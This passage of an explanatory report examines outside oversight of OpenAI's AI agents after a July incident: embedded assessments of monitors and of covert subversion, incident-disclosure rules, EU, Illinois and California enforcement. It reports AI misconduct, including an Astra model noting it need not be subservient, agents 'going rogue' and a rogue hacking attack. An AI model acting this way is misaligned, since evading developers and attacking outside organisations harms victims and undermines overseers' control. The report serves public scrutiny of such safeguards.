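OpenAI tested a different arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, while the July investigation was under way. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and supplied devices that never left the building. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and this time the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

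On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced longer assessments by four organisations. An embedded assessor works inside the company for a time, using some of the material its researchers use.

| Assessor | What it will study | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
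| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest trial-and-error training run so far | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only; selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | OpenAI's internal models and systems, without a published list |

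Apollo's work relates most closely to the worries about hidden deployments. Its team of six will spend four months examining four claims, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter thezvi: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that determined testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence against any of these claims would be important, but supporting evidence will be harder to interpret if the team has seen only part of the record.

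Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

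Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the clearest terms for this kind of assessment. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions of non-public information.

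The main restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI, which include the model most active in July. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will see them, but the public will have to trust the committee to act.

METR will set its own priorities within the training run, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a broader assessment of its monitors later. Goodfire is the least like an inspector, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks much like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

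### Whether this is employee-level access

In September Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. METR said in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment covers less than METR proposed, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026).

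Sydney Von Arx, whose research group helped expose the wiki case, describes the limits on the assessors in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Their scopes are narrow, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

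The lack of access to Slack matters because the most important question about 27 June is who knew what and why they let the test continue, and the answer is more likely to be in messages between staff than in a model's training data. Mowshowitz also criticises the four assessments because none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could find that every monitor works well without learning whether staff act on the alerts.

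Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed see the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that they should already have had. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, remaining staff may now hesitate to speak to assessors.

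OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and request official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

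This is a fair defence of a first attempt, since OpenAI chose competent assessors without being required to, and even critics such as Nathan Calvin call the collaborations reasonable if better ones follow. But it defends the promise poorly, because Altman made that promise before standards existed. The follow-up with Transluce, planned for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access, will be an early sign of whether the collaborations are improving.

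Anthropic made its pledge first, and METR had already worked inside the company. In March METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In November it published an assessment of how far Anthropic is using AI to speed up its own research, which NPR says prompted calls for regulation. Anthropic has a longer public record of outside scrutiny than most developers, but these were separate reviews rather than the work of a permanent team with an employee's access.

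### OpenAI's rules for reporting incidents

Assessors who visit for a few weeks still depend on the company to report what happens when they are away. On 16 September OpenAI published rules for disclosing cases of misaligned behaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe how they work. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the company's safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

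| Track | When OpenAI says it will report publicly |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Later, with no fixed deadline reported |

The slowest track, which also has the least certain timetable, is generally for complex cases involving other organisations, so it would cover an attack like the one in July. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but it may also delay details for legal or security reasons. Victims need to know much sooner than the public does, so a separate deadline for telling affected organisations would be useful.

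OpenAI decides which cases qualify for public disclosure. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them, but not to anyone outside the company. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, notes that the rules are voluntary, so the company can still withhold cases. OpenAI says it will favour openness when it is unsure how important a case is.

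The rules are still better than OpenAI's earlier practice, which it called "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". In one of the first six cases, an Astra model wrote itself notes saying it need not be subservient, a behaviour OpenAI found 27 times in training. It harmed nobody, and outsiders would probably never have discovered it. But the earliest behaviour in the six reports dated from October 2025, 11 months before OpenAI made it public. Deadlines that start only after somebody flags a case therefore cannot guarantee prompt disclosure.

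### What public authorities can compel

The Los Angeles Times reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared AI safeguards to the seat belts and traffic laws that made driving safer. Carmakers could not opt out of those laws, but public authority over AI developers is much patchier.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported at the time. The accord has had some influence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. A company that later removed its assessors would face embarrassment, but no penalty under the accord.

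Illinois has chosen to legislate on audits. Unlike a pledge, a legal duty can force an audit on a company that doesn't want one. But it will add little if the developer picks a friendly auditor and decides which records to show. The terms of the July investigation are a useful test for any such law, because an auditor limited to questions the company has agreed to could miss the most important failures.

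The European Union has the broadest powers. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model directly or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, the Commission could impose these fines from 2 August 2026. These powers are separate from the duties on high-risk systems, such as the Article 14 requirement for human oversight, which were postponed.

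OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025. The Next Web points out that this undercuts OpenAI's claim that no clear reporting standard exists. Under the code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and certain other serious harms within 15 days. These reports go to regulators, not the public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles its regulatory duties, including those on loss of control and incident response.

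It is less clear how far these powers reach inside a laboratory. The Act applies to providers that put models on the EU market. OpenAI never intended to sell the research model that did most of the damage in July, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need. The Commission may therefore have too few experts to understand a model it has the right to inspect.

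California's suit directly addresses the July attack, but it can change OpenAI's conduct only if a court grants an order or the company settles. The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge could then enforce some repairs that are now voluntary.

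The fines are less impressive, at $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK. If a court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, roughly the value of the computing credits the July investigators used. A court could count violations differently, for example by including misleading statements to users, and the state is also seeking any profits from the alleged misconduct. In the invented example of the $1 million test, a developer that had to pay for all the damage would have found it cheaper to stop.

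The suit may matter most for the evidence it produces. California's attorney general had already served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over relevant internal messages and its staff to testify under oath. That evidence could show why the test continued after 27 June. OpenAI could ask the court to keep some of it confidential, and a settlement might leave most of it unpublished.
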